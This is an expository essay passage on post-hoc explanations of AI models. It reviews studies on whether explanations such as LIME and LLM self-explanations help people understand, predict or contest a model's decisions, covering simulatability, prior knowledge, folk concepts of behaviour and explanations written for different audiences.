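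A physicist knows that the ideal gas law fails at high pressure, but the woman doesn't know where LIME fails. Sullivan points out that many people who receive explanations of AI systems don't know where the idealisations lie. Fleisher replies to sceptics that we should trust these explanations for the same reasons that we trust scientific models, such as successful predictions. A developer can check the predictions by running the network on new inputs, but an applicant usually can't. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) also accepts simplifications only if their makers acknowledge them, set limits on them and test them. In the woman's case, it would be enough to add the sentence "This holds only while you owe less than 20,000."

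Fleisher shows that being partly false doesn't disqualify an explanation. That doesn't mean LIME's explanations usually succeed, and Fleisher admits that successful uses may currently be rare. LIME and similar tools often give conflicting results about which features matter, and Sullivan cites researchers who kept such tools from detecting a classifier's most important feature.

### The task, the model and its mistakes

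A person who understands a model may still not understand the phenomenon it models. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that scientists need outside evidence to understand the phenomenon, such as experiments on the disease that a model predicts. They argue that more accurate predictions or more faithful explanations can't provide this understanding.

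*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three things that a person might understand. A decision boundary separates inputs that get one label from those that get another. The example in the table is a model that detects fake hotel reviews.

| Concept | Symbol | What a person tries to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Task decision boundary | f | whether the review is really fake |
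| Model decision boundary | g | whether the model labels it fake |
| Model error | z | whether the model's label is wrong |

They draw causal diagrams with arrows connecting these quantities, the explanation and the person's estimates. Most methods compute the explanation from the model alone, so the explanation has an arrow from g but none from f. The explanation can help the person guess the model's label when they can't see it. Once they can see it, the diagram shows no path by which the explanation could improve their estimate of the truth or of the model's error. The person has to supply that path from their own knowledge of the task.

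For example, an alien who knows no human language might use a model to help sort articles by topic. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien learns that the model associates this string of symbols with sport. A developer who knows what basketball is could spot a mistake, but the alien can't tell whether the association is correct, so it can do no better than accept every label.

The proof assumes that the explanation contains nothing beyond what the model provides and that the person brings no relevant knowledge, so the conclusion is not very surprising, but it helps explain why user studies get such mixed results. Chen and colleagues also suggest getting around this limit by adding information about errors. Even the alien could use a note that the model is right 90 per cent of the time when a certain word is important.

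A person's own knowledge can also mislead them. One model treated the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake review. This clue was useful because the fake reviews in its data were about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a review tend to leave out details such as the neighbourhood. A reader who relied on common sense would have rejected it as a mistake.

Chen and colleagues tested the role of prior knowledge with 242 people, who judged from someone's age and education whether that person earned more than $50,000. Each participant saw a prediction and a highlighted feature. For 106 of them, the researchers replaced the feature names with "A" and "B". These participants agreed with the predictions 70.64 per cent of the time, compared with 54.32 per cent for those who saw the real names.

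Another comparison involved 70 participants who believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. They agreed with predictions 90.71 per cent of the time when the explanation highlighted education, and 83.57 per cent when it highlighted age. The predictions were the same, so the highlighting seems to have caused the difference in agreement.

The researchers invented both the predictions and the explanations, so the study measures agreement rather than understanding. They acknowledge that it doesn't directly test their theorems. The study does show that people agree more readily when an explanation fits what they already believe.

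### Can people predict the model?

Researchers measure how well people understand the model itself by asking them to predict its outputs, a test known as simulatability. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, its output and an explanation, then predict the output for an altered input.

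In an early study from 2022, Colin and colleagues found no clear link between how faithful explanations of image classifiers were and how well people predicted the classifiers' outputs. For some sets of images, people did worse with the more faithful explanations. But the explanation methods also differed in appearance and complexity, and people can often guess the label of a photograph without any explanation.

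In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems. They gave 200 people charts of artificial data with a highlighted region, and asked them whether a simulated AI would put each chart in class A or class B. Participants practised on 20 charts with feedback and then predicted 20 more without it. The highlighting overlapped with the region the AI used by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent, depending on the participant's group.

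Participants predicted less accurately at 70 and 55 per cent faithfulness than at 100 per cent. Accuracy did not differ between 70 and 55 per cent, and the comparison between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive. So a method that scores slightly higher on faithfulness than another may not help people any more.

Only some participants predicted much better than chance, even when the highlighting was fully correct. Less accurate highlighting mainly reduced the number of people who did well, instead of lowering everyone's score a little. Some participants predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when Baer and colleagues asked what the AI had used. People's ratings of their own understanding matched their scores only when the explanations were fully correct. The study had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show how much the highlighting helped overall.

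Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, compared 28 participants' predictions of GPT-4's answers before and after they saw its explanations. Participants saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to an altered question. For instance, "Do all birds fly?" might become "Do some birds fly?"

| How the question changed | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
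|---|---|---|
| added background facts | 76% | 82% |
| replaced a key word | 76% | 80% |
| reversed an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| changed a word such as "all" or "some" | 82% | 84% |
| rewritten by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| rewritten by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| all questions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The overall gain in predicting GPT-4 was two percentage points, which could easily be chance with 100 predictions in each cell. Yet people felt that they understood the model much better, and their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

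The participants' comments help to explain this. Explanations worked when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question, but failed when the question changed a condition they had not covered. Some contained a persuasive detail that led people to abandon a correct prediction. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous.

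Language models benefited far more from the same kinds of explanation. In the full set of tests, a weaker model's predictions improved by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. Mayne and colleagues also used models to make the predictions and found gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points. These results may not apply to people. In Hong and Roth's study, the model agreed with the human participants' predictions only about 60 per cent of the time. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) also warns that models can make predictions without relying on the explanation.

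Studies of decisions also show mixed results. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments in which people worked with an AI. Explanations reliably helped people decide whether hotel reviews were fake, but barely helped them judge whether a text was positive or negative. The difference depended on how much the explanations added to what people could already do. Baer and colleagues cite a study in which incorrect explanations made people worse at identifying architectural styles, even after they stopped working with the AI.

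### Filling the gaps with beliefs and desires

People can misunderstand a faithful explanation by adding their own inferences to it. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) uses research on how people explain one another's actions to predict what they will add. People see human-like behaviour even in simple moving shapes. In a study the paper cites, computer science students also read human-like intentions into an AI's behaviour, particularly when its explanations were in ordinary language.

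Their main example is a self-driving car that crashes into a wall. Debris on its camera made it misread a 20 km/h sign as 50. It sped up, hit a bump it could not detect, and left the road.

| Folk concept | Meaning | In the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Intentionality | how the actor represents the world | the car "believes" the limit is 50 and "wants" to drive at 50 |
| Intent causes | things in the world that shaped this representation | the sign and the debris |
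| External causes | things that contributed without affecting the representation | the bump |

If an explanation leaves out one of these, people are likely to guess it. Suppose an investigator reports only that the car misread the sign. This is true, but a listener may conclude that the car can't read 20 km/h signs and expect it to speed past all of them. A listener who also hears about the debris will expect trouble only when the camera is dirty.

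Jacovi and colleagues propose judging an explanation by its coherence, which means that the understanding a person takes from it shouldn't conflict with the model's behaviour in other cases. A conflict doesn't count as a failure as long as the person can ask further questions and revise their understanding. This is a sensible way to run a conversation about a model, and it is close to what simulatability tests measure.

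But coherence depends on which cases a person sees. If an applicant believes that the postcode lender refused her for her low income, her own case fits that belief, as do 800 of the 1,000 files. The other 200 conflict with it, but she can't see them as the lender can. Jacovi and colleagues treat coherence as a practical substitute for correctness when nobody can establish what the model did, but when a network's file is available, researchers can check the explanation directly.

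### One explanation for an engineer and an applicant?

Developers and applicants ask different questions about a model. In Chen and colleagues' terms, a doctor mainly wants to understand the task, while a rejected applicant wants to understand the model's decisions and errors. A developer wants to understand the errors, and can also use technical detail that the applicant would not understand.

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of fake-review detection, warns that users may find a faithful account of a model's internals opaque or arbitrary. Writing a separate explanation for each audience helps, but it also gives the writer more freedom to mislead.

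An engineer who investigates a network usually wants the truth, while a lender may prefer that an applicant not learn it. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt and Raidl (2022) argue that most situations in which people request explanations are like the lender's. Several explanations are usually available for the same decision, and the lender can choose the most convenient. The applicant may not be suspicious. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues argue that people too readily trust explanations that follow the field's advice on how to explain well.

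Some facts are simple enough to be useful to both the engineer and the applicant. If they learn that the network uses only her postcode, the engineer knows what to fix and the applicant knows what to contest. In a larger network, the engineer may need to know which components carry the information about postcodes, while the applicant needs to know whether a different postcode would have changed her result. Both answers can come from the same causal analysis. The applicant's explanation can leave out the components, but as Fleisher points out, if the lender says it rejected her because of her income, the decision should really have depended on her income.
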